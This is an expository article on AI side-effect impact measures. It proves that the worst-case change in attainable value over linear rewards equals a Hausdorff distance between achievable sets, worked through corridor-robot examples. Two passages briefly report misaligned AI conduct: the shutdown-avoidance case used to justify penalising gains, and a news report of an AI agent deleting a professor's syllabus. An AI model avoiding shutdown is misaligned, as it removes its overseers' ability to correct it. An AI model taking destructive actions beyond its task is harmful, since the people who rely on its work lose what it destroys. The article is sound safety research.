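# Worst-case change in attainable value over linear reward functions

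## Impact, attainable value and rewards built from features

Worst-case change in attainable value measures how much one action alters what an agent could still achieve. It belongs to AI safety research on impact measures, which are penalties or limits meant to keep an agent from disturbing its surroundings more than its task requires. The best-known impact measures average the change over a set of test goals, while the worst-case version takes the largest change over an entire class of goals. It has a geometric form when every goal in the class is a weighted sum of known features. No single paper covers the whole subject, which draws on convex analysis, planning with several objectives, apprenticeship learning (learning a task by watching an expert) and work on side effects.

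### Markov decision processes and attainable value

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. A reward function R assigns a number to each pair of state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

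Suppose a delivery robot works beside a corridor that is either clear or blocked. While the corridor is clear, the robot can wait, which changes nothing, or unload a heavy pallet, which blocks the corridor from the next step on. While it is blocked, the robot can wait or try to shift the pallet. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/9, a value chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

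The attainable value of a reward function R in a state s, written V*_R(s), is the highest expected discounted reward that any policy can achieve starting from s. Q*_R(s,a) is the highest expected discounted reward an agent can achieve if it takes action a in s and acts optimally afterwards. It equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected attainable value of the next state.

Suppose a reward function gives a reward of 1 for every step that begins with the corridor clear. From the clear state, the robot can wait forever and collect 10. From the blocked state, its best plan is to keep trying to shift the pallet, and the value v of that plan satisfies v = 0.9 × (1/9 × 10 + 8/9 × v), so v = 5. Unloading the pallet therefore reduces the attainable value for this goal from 10 to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, a loss of 4.5.

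If the reward is 1 for each pallet unloaded and 0 otherwise, unloading now leads to a best total of about 1.82, while waiting one step first leads to about 1.64. Unloading now therefore raises the best total for this goal by about 0.18, even though it lowers it for another by 4.5.

### Why designers want to limit impact

This matters because designers usually cannot write down exactly the reward they want. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) describe reward design as a game of several rounds, in which the designers supply a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers see what went wrong and correct it. In their example, a faulty reward leads a factory robot to break expensive equipment, and correcting the reward the next morning does not repair the equipment. The harm from a mistake lasts one round if the right goal is still attainable, but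 continues through every later round if the mistake destroys the means of pursuing that goal.

The usual remedy is to patch the reward by hand after each unwanted behaviour. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that this is tedious and offers no guarantee once the agent meets a new situation. The paper splits a reward into a part about the task and a part about everything else in the environment, and attributes most of the difficulty to the second part, since it has to cover whatever could go wrong outside the task. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an example from ordinary office work, in which a year of lecture notes was also lost.

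Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a more general argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They model a designer with a true reward over outcomes and an agent that maximises a fixed proxy for it. They call a result catastrophic when its true reward falls below a threshold between what an agent achieves with no information and what a capable agent achieves when optimising an unrelated goal. Under the conditions of their theorems, a capable agent maximising the proxy produces a catastrophic result unless the designer has put an impractically large amount of information into the proxy. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from competence. They propose constraining the agent's capabilities by the right amount. Impact measures instead leave the agent capable and the proxy imperfect, but penalise actions that change what remains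 possible.

What an agent can still do after its current task matters because it usually has other tasks to do later. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) bases its approach on this. For example, an agent that breaks a vase while crossing a room can never afterwards earn a reward for putting flowers in it.

### Baselines, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation

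Most proposals subtract λ times a measure of deviation from the reward the designer wrote, where λ sets how heavily the deviation counts. The deviation is measured between the actual situation and a baseline. The baseline may be the state in which the agent started, the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing since the start, or the state it would have reached if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action only. "Doing nothing" is usually a designated no-op action; for the robot, it is waiting. Each baseline creates different odd incentives, and researchers still disagree about which is best.

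The deviation measure needs as much care as the baseline. Counting raw differences between states treats a box moved aside like a box wedged for good in a corner. A simple alternative charges the agent according to how hard it has become to get back to the baseline state, but Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, note that this charge hits its ceiling at the first irreversible act: breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. They propose relative reachability, which looks at every state the agent might want to reach. Let reach(x, y) be the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can secure, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if y is out of reach. For a current state s and a baseline state s′, the penalty is

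d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0),

where y runs over all |S| states. This is the average loss of reachability, with gains counted as zero. In the corridor, let the robot unload the pallet and compare the blocked state with the clear one. The reachability of "clear" has fallen from 1 to 0.5, that of "blocked" has risen from 0.9 to 1, and the penalty is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. Without discounting it would be zero, since the robot will shift the pallet eventually. The undiscounted form registers only permanent losses.

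Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. The designer supplies n auxiliary reward functions, often drawn at random, and the agent pays for changing what it could attain under each. In the form given by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the agent optimises

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − (λ/n) Σ_i |Q*_i(s,a) − Q*_i(s,no-op)|,

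where Q*_i belongs to the i-th auxiliary reward. The 2019 version took the sum and divided it by the total attainable value under the no-op, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards would cancel. With the two corridor goals as auxiliary rewards, unloading the pallet changes attainable value by 4.5 and 0.18, and the robot pays about 2.34 times λ.

The absolute value bars mean that the agent is penalized for gains in attainable value as well as losses. Although nobody minds an agent becoming better at the right goal, Turner and colleagues defended penalizing gains in 2019 with the case of an agent that foresees its own shutdown. Avoiding shutdown raises its attainable value for almost every goal compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would let the agent escape correction without penalty. Otherwise the measure is closely related to relative reachability, which under mild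 conditions amounts to using one auxiliary reward per state, each giving 1 on arrival there, and counting only the decreases in attainable value.

Both measures concern the agent's own prospects. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point about AUP and the future-task penalty, noting that they protect the agent's options, which may differ from those of the people around it. The loss of 4.5 in the corridor represents an inconvenience to pedestrians only because one of the goals happens to reward a clear corridor.

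### What a finite sample leaves open

AUP, as proposed, does not require the true reward to be among the auxiliary ones. The case for it rests on the conjecture that attainable values for different goals tend to rise and fall together, and the original experiments give this some support. However, such a correlation does not bound the change for the true reward. If the average change over n auxiliary rewards is at most ε, then the change for any one of them is at most nε, but nothing follows about a reward outside the set.

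The corridor example shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose the single auxiliary reward gives 2 for each step with the corridor clear and 9 for each pallet unloaded. If the robot waits, the most it can attain is 20. If it unloads, it collects 11 at once and then faces a blocked corridor with an attainable value of 10, for a total of 11 + 0.9 × 10 = 20. The penalty for unloading is therefore zero, but the attainable value for keeping the corridor clear, a goal built from the same features, falls from 10 to 5.5. The exact tie is contrived, but auxiliary rewards near this one give penalties near zero, and the loss to the other goal stays the same size.

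The later theory of AUP-like penalties also concerns averages, so it does not address the worst case. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) consider an assistant that does not know the true reward but has a fixed chance p of learning it at each step. They prove that a good policy in the meantime maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which equals p/(1 − p) times the expected shortfall in attainable value compared with a baseline policy. The expectation is over a probability distribution of rewards. This is the right quantity for a designer who trusts the distribution, but it allows a gain for common goals to offset a severe loss for a rare one.

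The literature contains only scattered worst-case statements. In an appendix to the 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues show that if each of two states can reach the other with certainty in at most k steps, then for any reward function with values between 0 and 1, their attainable values differ by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). This is because the agent can always return to the other state, even if it earns nothing on the way, and then act as it would have from there. With γ = 0.9 and k = 5, the bound is about 4.1 out of a possible 10. The bound does not apply to the corridor, where no fixed number of tries is certain to move the pallet. An older proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein, which Naiff and Goel (2023) restate in a common notation in *Low-impact agency*, takes a maximum over a set of utility functions. However, it compares the expected utility after acting with the expected utility after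 not acting, so it doesn't measure how well the agent could do if it pursued each goal.

Putting a maximum where AUP has an average gives the quantity of interest. For a class of reward functions 𝓡, it is

max over R in 𝓡 of |Q*_R(s,a) − Q*_R(s,no-op)|.

A limit on the worst-case change in attainable value holds for every reward function in the class, including those nobody thought to sample. But someone must choose the class. If it contains every bounded reward function, an action will often count as drastic because of a goal that no person holds, while a short list can again leave out rewards that matter.

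### Linear rewards and feature expectations

Rewards built from features lie between the two. Let φ(s,a) be the vector of values of d fixed features when the agent takes action a in state s. A linear reward function has the form R_w(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + … + w_dφ_d(s,a), where w is a weight vector. There are infinitely many such functions, one for each w, but they all use the same d features. In the corridor, let φ₁ be 1 when a step begins with the corridor clear and φ₂ be 1 when the robot unloads a pallet. The three goals used so far then correspond to w = (1, 0), w = (0, 1) and w = (2, 9).

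Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, popularised rewards that are linear in features with the example of motorway driving. Most drivers could list what they care about, such as collisions, the distance to the next car or the choice of lane, but few could state the weights. Whether one can list the features is contentious. The 2019 AUP paper differs from earlier work on this point because it does not assume that the correct reward is linear in state features. AUP therefore needs less knowledge from the designer, but it gives up the structure from which a bound could follow.

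That structure begins with a fact about a single policy. Let π be a policy with a given starting state. Its expected discounted reward under weights w is

V^π_w = E[Σ_t γ^t w·φ(s_t,a_t)]

= w·E[Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t,a_t)] = w·μ(π).

The second line uses only the linearity of expectation. The vector μ(π), which contains the expected discounted total of each feature, is called the feature expectations. Once it is known, the value of π under any linear reward takes a single dot product to compute, with no further planning or simulation.

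One can compute the feature expectations μ(π) from the policy's occupancy measure x(s,a), which is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with a visit at time t counting γ^t. Multiplying each occupancy by the feature vector of that state and action and adding up the results gives μ(π) = Σ x(s,a) φ(s,a). *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) uses the same sum for problems with a fixed number of steps. The occupancies here add up to 1/(1 − γ), as in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026). Other papers, including *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026), multiply by 1 − γ so that the occupancies form a probability distribution, and must then divide by the same factor to recover the return.

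Consider a robot that starts with the corridor clear, unloads a pallet with probability 1/3 whenever the corridor is clear (and otherwise waits), and always tries to shift the pallet when it is blocked. Let c and b be its total discounted time in the clear and blocked states. Discounted time in a state must equal the starting contribution plus γ times what flows in from the previous step, a balance that *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls flow conservation. Here it gives two equations:

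c = 1 + 0.9 × (2/3 c + 1/9 b) = 1 + 0.6c + 0.1b

b = 0.9 × (1/3 c + 8/9 b) = 0.3c + 0.8b

The second equation gives b = 1.5c. Substituting this into the first gives c = 4 and b = 6, which sum to 10, as they should. Two thirds of the clear time is spent waiting and one third unloading.

| State and action | Occupancy | Features (clear, unloaded) | Contribution to μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, wait | 8/3 | (1, 0) | (8/3, 0) |
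| Clear, unload | 4/3 | (1, 1) | (4/3, 4/3) |
| Blocked, shift | 6 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Total | 10 | | (4, 4/3) |

So μ = (4, 4/3). Under w = (1, 0) this policy is worth 4, while the attainable value is 10. Under w = (2, 9) it is worth 8 + 12 = 20, the most any policy can attain. The table also lets us recover the policy's probabilities. Dividing the occupancy of an action by the total for its state gives the probability of taking that action there, so the robot unloads with probability (4/3)/4 = 1/3.

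Feature expectations also let us compare two policies under every weight vector. Abbeel and Ng use the inequality |w·μ(π) − w·μ(π′)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(π′)‖, where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, to show that a learner whose feature expectations are close to an expert's performs nearly as well as the expert under a reward that nobody has written down. A robot that always waits has μ = (10, 0), which is about 6.15 from (4, 4/3). The values of the two policies therefore differ by at most about 6.15 for weight vectors of length up to 1, and they differ by that much when w has length 1 and points from one μ to the other. This bound applies to two fixed policies, whereas attainable value lets the agent choose a new policy for each w.

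## The proof that worst-case change is a distance between two sets

If the agent may choose a new policy for each weight vector, the single point μ(π) becomes the set of all feature expectations that some policy can produce. Let K be this set when the agent begins with the action being evaluated, and L the set when it begins with the no-op. The feature expectations in both sets include the features of that first step. Abbeel and Ng's inequality for two policies then becomes an equality for the two sets. For weight vectors of length at most 1, the worst-case change in attainable value equals the Hausdorff distance between K and L, which is the greatest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other.

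The ingredients of the proof are all published. The identity for an action and a no-op is a short deduction from them.

### The occupancy polytope

Let ρ(s) be the probability of starting in state s, and P(s | s′,a′) the probability of moving to s after action a′ in state s′. The occupancy measure x of any policy satisfies x(s,a) ≥ 0 and, for every state s,

Σ_a x(s,a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′,a′) x(s′,a′).

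This is the balance behind the two corridor equations, written for any MDP. Milosevic and Scherf (2025) derive the equations in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* by splitting off the first step of a trajectory. The remainder is the same kind of sum starting one step later, hence the factor γ.

Conversely, any nonnegative x that solves these equations is the occupancy measure of the policy that takes action a in state s with probability x(s,a)/Σ_a x(s,a). Once these probabilities are fixed, the discounted times in the states must solve a linear system with one equation per state, which has exactly one solution because γ is below 1. Both x and the policy's true occupancy measure give a solution, so they agree. In a state with no occupancy the quotient is 0/0, and the policy can do anything there, as Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Reward Design for Markov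 Decision Processes*.

Letting policies use memory does not enlarge the set of occupancies. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines a general policy as a rule that may depend on the whole history of states and actions. The occupancies of such a policy still obey the flow equations, which use only the fact that the next state depends on the current state and action. Some memoryless policy therefore has the same occupancies and earns the same under every reward. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, credit Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger with showing that memoryless randomised policies suffice for several discounted objectives at once. Etessami and colleagues work without discounting, where the expected number of visits to a state can be infinite, and they have to preprocess the model before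 a similar argument works.

The nonnegative solutions of finitely many linear equations form a polyhedron. This one is bounded, because the occupancies add up to 1/(1 − γ), so it is a polytope. Occupancies are useful because value is linear in them, while it is usually not linear in the policy's probabilities. Suppose the corridor robot unloads with probability u whenever the corridor is clear and always tries to shift the pallet when the corridor is blocked. Its discounted time with the corridor clear is 1/(0.1 + 0.45u), which is not linear in u. In terms of occupancies, the same quantity is the sum x(clear, wait) + x(clear, unload).

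The corners of the polytope are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Wu and colleagues prove this in two halves. The first half shows that the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy is a corner. If it were a mixture of two others, both would be zero wherever it is zero, because occupancies cannot be negative and a positive entry in either would make the mixture positive. All three would then put weight on the same single action in every state the policy visits, which would make them identical. The second half shows that every corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. Each corner of a polytope is the unique maximiser of some linear function, which can be treated as a reward. Every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, and that policy's occupancy measure maximises the function, so it must be the corner.

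Several deterministic policies may share one corner. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) attributes this to states that a policy never reaches, where its choice of action makes no difference. Starting from the clear corridor, the corridor robot has four deterministic policies but only three corners, because if it always waits there, it never meets a pallet and its plan for pallets doesn't matter.

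### From occupancies to the achievable set

The feature expectations μ = Σ x(s,a) φ(s,a) are linear in x, so the achievable set is the image of the occupancy polytope under a linear map. If x is a weighted average of the polytope's corners, then μ is the same weighted average of the corners' images. The achievable set is therefore the convex hull of the points that deterministic policies produce.

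*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) uses this argument for problems with a fixed number of steps. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) states the discounted version as a lemma, assuming that every state has a positive chance of being the starting state. The linear-map argument does not need this assumption, which usually fails here because an agent can be in only a few states after a particular action.

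The map discards most of the detail in the occupancy polytope. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this polytope lies in a space of dimension |S|(|A| − 1), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states and four actions, the dimension is 300, but with two features the polytope's image is only a polygon in the plane. Many corners of the polytope map to points inside the polygon or to the same point as another corner.

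From the clear corridor, the three corners land at these points:

- (10, 0), if the robot always waits;
- (20/11, 20/11), or about (1.82, 1.82), if it unloads whenever it can and keeps trying to shift the pallet in between;
- (1, 1), if it unloads once and leaves the pallet where it is.

Etessami and colleagues give the example of an agent with two targets and three possible actions, which reach the targets with probabilities (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5). By choosing among the actions at random, the agent can obtain any mixture of these three vectors, so the achievable set is the whole triangle with those vectors as its corners.

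If an agent tosses a coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow, some memoryless policy has the same feature expectations as this mixture. Dividing the mixture's occupancy of each state-action pair by its occupancy of the state gives that policy's action probabilities. In the corridor, an even mixture of "always wait" and "always unload and shift" has feature expectations of about (5.91, 0.91), and the matching memoryless policy unloads with probability 2/13. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities instead gives a policy that unloads with probability 1/2, and its feature expectations are about (3.08, 1.54).

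The sets K and L need one small adjustment. K becomes the set of all vectors φ(s,a) + γμ, where μ is achievable when the next state is drawn from P(· | s,a). L is defined the same way, with the no-op in place of a. Scaling and shifting a convex polytope gives another convex polytope, so everything above still holds.

### Attainable value as a support function

The support function of a convex set K is

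h_K(w) = max over z in K of w·z.

In the plane, one can picture a straight line perpendicular to w that slides in the direction of w until it is about to leave K. The last points it touches are the best feature totals for a goal with those weights. A policy with feature expectations z is worth w·z, and K contains exactly the feature expectations that are available after the action, so

Q*_w(s,a) = h_K(w) and Q*_w(s,no-op) = h_L(w).

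Nothing has been approximated. The attainable value of every linear reward, for all infinitely many w, can be read off one polytope.

Haddad and Halder (2022), in *A Note on the Hausdorff Distance between Norm Balls*, list the properties of support functions used in the rest of the argument. Doubling w doubles h_K(w), so a limit on the size of w only fixes the units for measuring change. h_K is convex in w because it is a maximum of linear functions. It also determines K. If a point lies outside K, some hyperplane separates it from K, and the weight vector w perpendicular to that hyperplane, pointing toward the point's side, gives the point a higher score than h_K(w). Two situations with equal attainable values for every linear reward therefore have the same achievable set.

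*Persistence Spheres* (Pegoraro, 2026) also recalls that the support function of a sum of sets is the sum of their support functions. The sum of two sets consists of every point of the first added to every point of the second. In an MDP, this lets us write the familiar recursion for attainable value in terms of sets. The achievable set K is φ(s,a) plus γ times the probability-weighted sum of the achievable sets of the possible next states. Taking support functions of both sides gives back Q*_w(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V*_w(s′).

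### Why the largest gap is a Hausdorff distance

Let ‖·‖ be a norm for measuring distances between feature vectors. The size of a weight vector w is then measured by the dual norm ‖w‖_*, the largest value of w·x over all x with ‖x‖ ≤ 1, so w·x ≤ ‖w‖_* ‖x‖ for all w and x. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. If every weight may range from −1 to 1, the relevant size of w is its largest absolute entry, and the matching distance is the ℓ1 distance, the sum of absolute differences over the features. Weight sets that are not norm balls need separate treatment.

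Write dist(z, L) for the distance from z to the nearest point of L. The identity is

max over ‖w‖_* ≤ 1 of |h_K(w) − h_L(w)| = δ(K, L),

where δ(K, L) is the larger of max over z in K of dist(z, L) and max over y in L of dist(y, K). König (2018), in *Computational Aspects of the Hausdorff Distance in Unbounded Dimension*, proves it for every norm. Haddad and Halder and Pegoraro state the Euclidean case. The proof has two directions.

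*The gap never exceeds the distance.* Take any w with ‖w‖_* ≤ 1 and let z be a point of K with w·z = h_K(w). Some point y of L lies within δ(K, L) of z. Then

h_K(w) = w·y + w·(z − y) ≤ h_L(w) + ‖w‖_* ‖z − y‖ ≤ h_L(w) + δ(K, L).

Exchanging K and L gives the same bound on h_L(w) − h_K(w).

*Some weight vector reaches the distance.* If δ = δ(K, L) is zero there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, let z be a point at distance δ from the other set, and suppose that z lies in K; if it lies in L, exchange the names. The open ball of radius δ around z contains no point of L. Both the ball and L are convex, so a hyperplane separates them. In other words, there is a vector w, which we can scale to ‖w‖_* = 1, such that w·y ≤ w·x for every y in L and every x in the ball. Over the ball, w·x comes arbitrarily close to w·z − δ. Therefore

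h_L(w) ≤ w·z − δ ≤ h_K(w) − δ,

and the gap at w is at least δ. König finds w by a slightly different route, from the subgradients (generalised slopes) of the distance function at the point of L nearest to z.

Only the second direction uses convexity, which K and L have because the agent can follow randomised policies. If the agent could follow only deterministic policies, K and L would be scattered points, and the distance between them could exceed any change in attainable value.

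The second direction also shows that the guarantee is exact. For each pair of sets, the attainable value of some goal in the class changes by the full distance, so no smaller bound would hold.

In the corridor, with unloading as the action and waiting as the no-op, the two sets are triangles.

| First action | Set | Corners |
|---|---|---|
| Unload | K | (5.5, 1), (1.82, 1.82), (1, 1) |
| Wait | L | (10, 0), (2.64, 1.64), (1.9, 0.9) |

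Let each weight range from −1 to 1. No point of K has a first coordinate above 5.5 or a second coordinate below 1, so the ℓ1 distance from (10, 0) to K is 4.5 + 1 = 5.5. The weight vector (1, −1) attains it. This goal rewards a clear corridor and penalises each pallet unloaded. Unloading lowers its attainable value from 10 to 4.5, a loss of 5.5, compared with a loss of 4.5 for the goal that rewards only a clear corridor.

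In the other direction, no point of K is further than 1 from L. With weights (−1, 1), the attainable value rises by exactly 1, from −1 to 0. The Hausdorff distance is therefore 5.5.

The geometry also explains why the auxiliary reward with weights (2, 9) showed no change in attainable value. Each triangle has an edge on the line 2z₁ + 9z₂ = 20, so the maximum value for those weights is 20 in both sets.

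### When only losses count

A worst-case measure that ignores gains, as relative reachability does, drops the absolute value:

max over ‖w‖_* ≤ 1 of (h_L(w) − h_K(w)) = max over y in L of dist(y, K).

The right side is the directed distance from L to K. It measures how far the agent can fall short, after the action, of what it could have attained after the no-op. The proof is the half of the one above in which z is taken from L. The left side cannot be negative, because w = 0 gives zero.

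*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) defines this distance too, calls it the one-sided Hausdorff distance, and uses it to compare sets of reward functions. Its norm is the largest coordinate difference, but the definition is otherwise the same.

In the corridor, the directed distance is 5.5 from L to K and 1 from K to L. The largest loss exceeds the largest gain, so both versions of the measure give 5.5. They differ in the shutdown case that Turner and colleagues used to defend penalising gains. Suppose the no-op leads to shutdown, after which all features stay at zero, and the action prevents shutdown. If the agent can still sit idle with all features at zero after the action, then L is a single point inside K. No goal loses anything, so the directed distance from L to K is zero. The Hausdorff distance may be very large, because K can extend far from that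 point.

A convex set lies inside another exactly when its support function is nowhere larger. All the change is then in one direction, and Haddad and Halder note that one can leave out the absolute value. In the corridor, neither triangle contains the other, because (10, 0) lies outside K and (1, 1) lies outside L. An action often closes some possibilities and opens others, and measuring all the change then takes both directed distances.

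### The closest published result: menus of first actions

*Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* proves a directed version of the identity for a different purpose. An agent must choose a menu of first actions to keep available before it learns the reward's weight vector, whose entries lie between −1 and 1. Once it learns the weights, it picks an action from the menu and plans the remaining steps without restriction. The aim is to find how much value the agent can lose by not having the other first actions.

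Let P be the convex hull of all feature totals that the agent could reach with every first action available, and let P_M be the hull of those it can reach with menu M. The worst-case loss is

max over w in [−1,1]^d of (h_P(w) − h_{P_M}(w)) = max over corners u of P of dist₁(u, P_M),

where dist₁ is the ℓ1 distance. It is enough to check the corners of P because the distance from a moving point to a fixed convex set is a convex function of the point, and a convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. The paper's proof expands P_M by ℓ1 balls of radius ε. The loss is at most ε exactly when the expanded set contains P.

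The distance is measured to the hull of the whole menu, which can be closer than any single action's outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, the agent keeps two actions with totals (0, 0) and (2, 4) and loses a third with total (1, 3). The lost point is at distance 4 from (0, 0) and 2 from (2, 4), but only 1/2 from (1.5, 3), which lies on the segment between them. The worst loss is therefore 1/2. One choice of weights that gives this loss is (−1, 1/2), where the lost outcome is worth 1/2 and both retained outcomes are worth 0.

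A menu loses nothing under any weight vector exactly when each corner of P is still reachable through some retained action. If every corner is still reachable, nothing is lost, because sets with the same corners have the same support function. If no retained action reaches some corner u, there is a weight vector that makes u strictly better than every other point of P, and under that weight vector the menu's best attainable value is lower than before.

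The paper's dispatch terminal has four departure bays, which give access to these totals:

| Bay | Achievable totals |
|---|---|
| a | (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 2) |
| b | (0, 2), (2, 2) |
| c | (0, 0), (0, 2) |
| d₀ | (2, 0), (2, 2) |

The full hull is a square with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). No single bay reaches all four corners, but a and b together do, and so do c and d₀. The total (1, 2) lies on an edge of the square, so it can tie for best but never be the only best total, and removing it would not reduce attainable value. Keeping only bay a would reduce attainable value by 1 in the worst case, which is the distance from (0, 2) to the triangle of bay a's outcomes.

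A corollary shows that corner coverage can be tested with finitely many rewards. The test uses one weight vector for each corner of P, chosen to make that corner the unique best point. A menu that preserves the attainable value for all of these weight vectors preserves it for every weight vector. The same test weights work for every menu. The paper also constructs cases in which fewer weight vectors are not enough.

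*Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* begins with deterministic graphs and a fixed number of steps, then extends its results to random transitions using occupancy polytopes. Discounting over an unlimited horizon changes only the flow equations.

The step from menus to impact measures is larger, because P_M always lies inside P. Removing options cannot raise attainable value, so the paper needs only one directed distance. The corner condition also becomes weaker when the sets are not nested. A corner of P cannot be a mixture of other points in P, so the menu must contain an action that reaches it exactly. After an ordinary action, each corner of L only has to lie somewhere in K. In the corridor, waiting makes the corner (2.64, 1.64) available. After unloading, that point lies partway along an edge of K, and the robot can still reach it, but only by randomising. Losses in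 both directions vanish only if K and L are the same set.

### A loss that no corner of the weight box reveals

The running example adapts another example from the menu paper. An agent in a hallway is about to settle permanently in one of three rooms. The first feature records the use of a special tool, and the second records the electric charge available. The store offers (0, 0) per step, the charging room offers (0, 4) and the workshop offers (1, 2). If we discount from the moment of entry and multiply by 1 − γ, each room's normalised total equals its features per step. With γ = 0.9, a normalised change of 1 corresponds to a change of 10 in ordinary discounted value.

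After a no-op, all three rooms are open, so L is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 2). The action locks the workshop permanently, so K is the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 4). K lies inside L, so the action causes only losses. The lost corner (1, 2) is at ℓ1 distance 1 from K, where the nearest point is (0, 2). The worst-case change for weights in [−1,1]² is therefore 1.

A designer might try to find this number by testing extreme goals, those that weight each feature as strongly as the box allows.

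| Weights | Store | Charging room | Workshop | Loss when the workshop is locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | −4 | −3 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The loss is zero at all four corners of the weight box, because at each corner the best choice is the store or the charging room and the agent would not have used the workshop. The agent that loses the most value without the workshop is one that wants the tool and is indifferent to charge.

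The loss at any weight vector has a simple formula. The workshop is worth w₁ + 2w₂, and the better of the other two rooms is worth max(0, 4w₂). Subtracting and replacing negative results by zero gives

loss(w) = max(0, w₁ − 2|w₂|).

The loss is positive only in a narrow wedge around the direction (1, 0). Random draws of weights can easily miss this wedge, and the corners of the box all lie outside it.

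Testing corners would work if the loss were a convex function of w. Every point of the box is a weighted average of its corners, and a convex function's value at that point is at most the same weighted average of its values at the corners. But the loss is the difference between two attainable values, and it need not be convex even though each of them is convex in w.

The right-hand side of the box shows how this happens. On this side, w₁ = 1; let w₂ = t. For t between −1/2 and 1/2, the workshop is the best room after the no-op, so h_L = 1 + 2t. With the workshop locked, h_K is 0 up to t = 0, where the agent switches from the store to the charging room, and 4t after that. The gap h_L − h_K is therefore 1 + 2t before the switch and 1 − 2t after it, so the upward bend in h_K produces a peak in the gap at t = 0, the middle of the side.

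König draws the same general conclusion that one cannot restrict the search for the largest gap to the extreme points of the dual ball. The gap can also have many separate peaks. Haddad and Halder compare a ball of radius 1 in three dimensions with the cube that just encloses it. Over weight vectors of Euclidean length 1, the gap between their support functions is zero along the coordinate axes and has eight maxima of √3 − 1, or about 0.73, one towards each corner of the cube. These peaks are equally high because the ball and cube share a symmetry that two achievable sets will rarely share.

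The test weights from the menu paper detect the locked workshop, since one of them must make the workshop the unique best room, but they may not measure the loss correctly. The weights (1, 0.4) qualify because they give the workshop 1.8 and the charging room 1.6, yet the loss at those weights is only 0.2. Finding the worst loss requires checking the corners of L instead of the corners of the weight box. The corner of L furthest from K is (1, 2), and its nearest point in K is (0, 2). Their difference, (1, 0), is the weight vector at which the loss reaches 1.

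## Which rewards the guarantee covers

A limit on the worst-case change in attainable value is only as useful as the class of rewards it covers. The designer chooses this class by listing features and deciding which weights to allow. The allowed weights determine how to measure the distance between K and L, and that distance can reflect only differences in the listed features.

### How the weight set fixes the distance

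Let W be the set of allowed weight vectors, and suppose that it is convex, closed and bounded and contains zero. For a difference x between two vectors of feature totals, let h_W(x) be the maximum of w·x over all w in W. The largest loss over the class is then

max over w in W of (h_L(w) − h_K(w)) = max over y in L of min over z in K of h_W(y − z).

This follows from the minimax theorem. For a fixed w, the gap h_L(w) − h_K(w) is the maximum over y in L of the minimum over z in K of w·(y − z). When we also maximise over w in W, the order of the two maxima doesn't matter, so we can fix y and consider the maximum over w of the minimum over z. The theorem lets us swap these two, because W and K are convex, closed and bounded and w·(y − z) is linear in each variable. The inner maximum over w of w·(y − z) is then h_W(y − z). Swapping K and L gives the largest gain.

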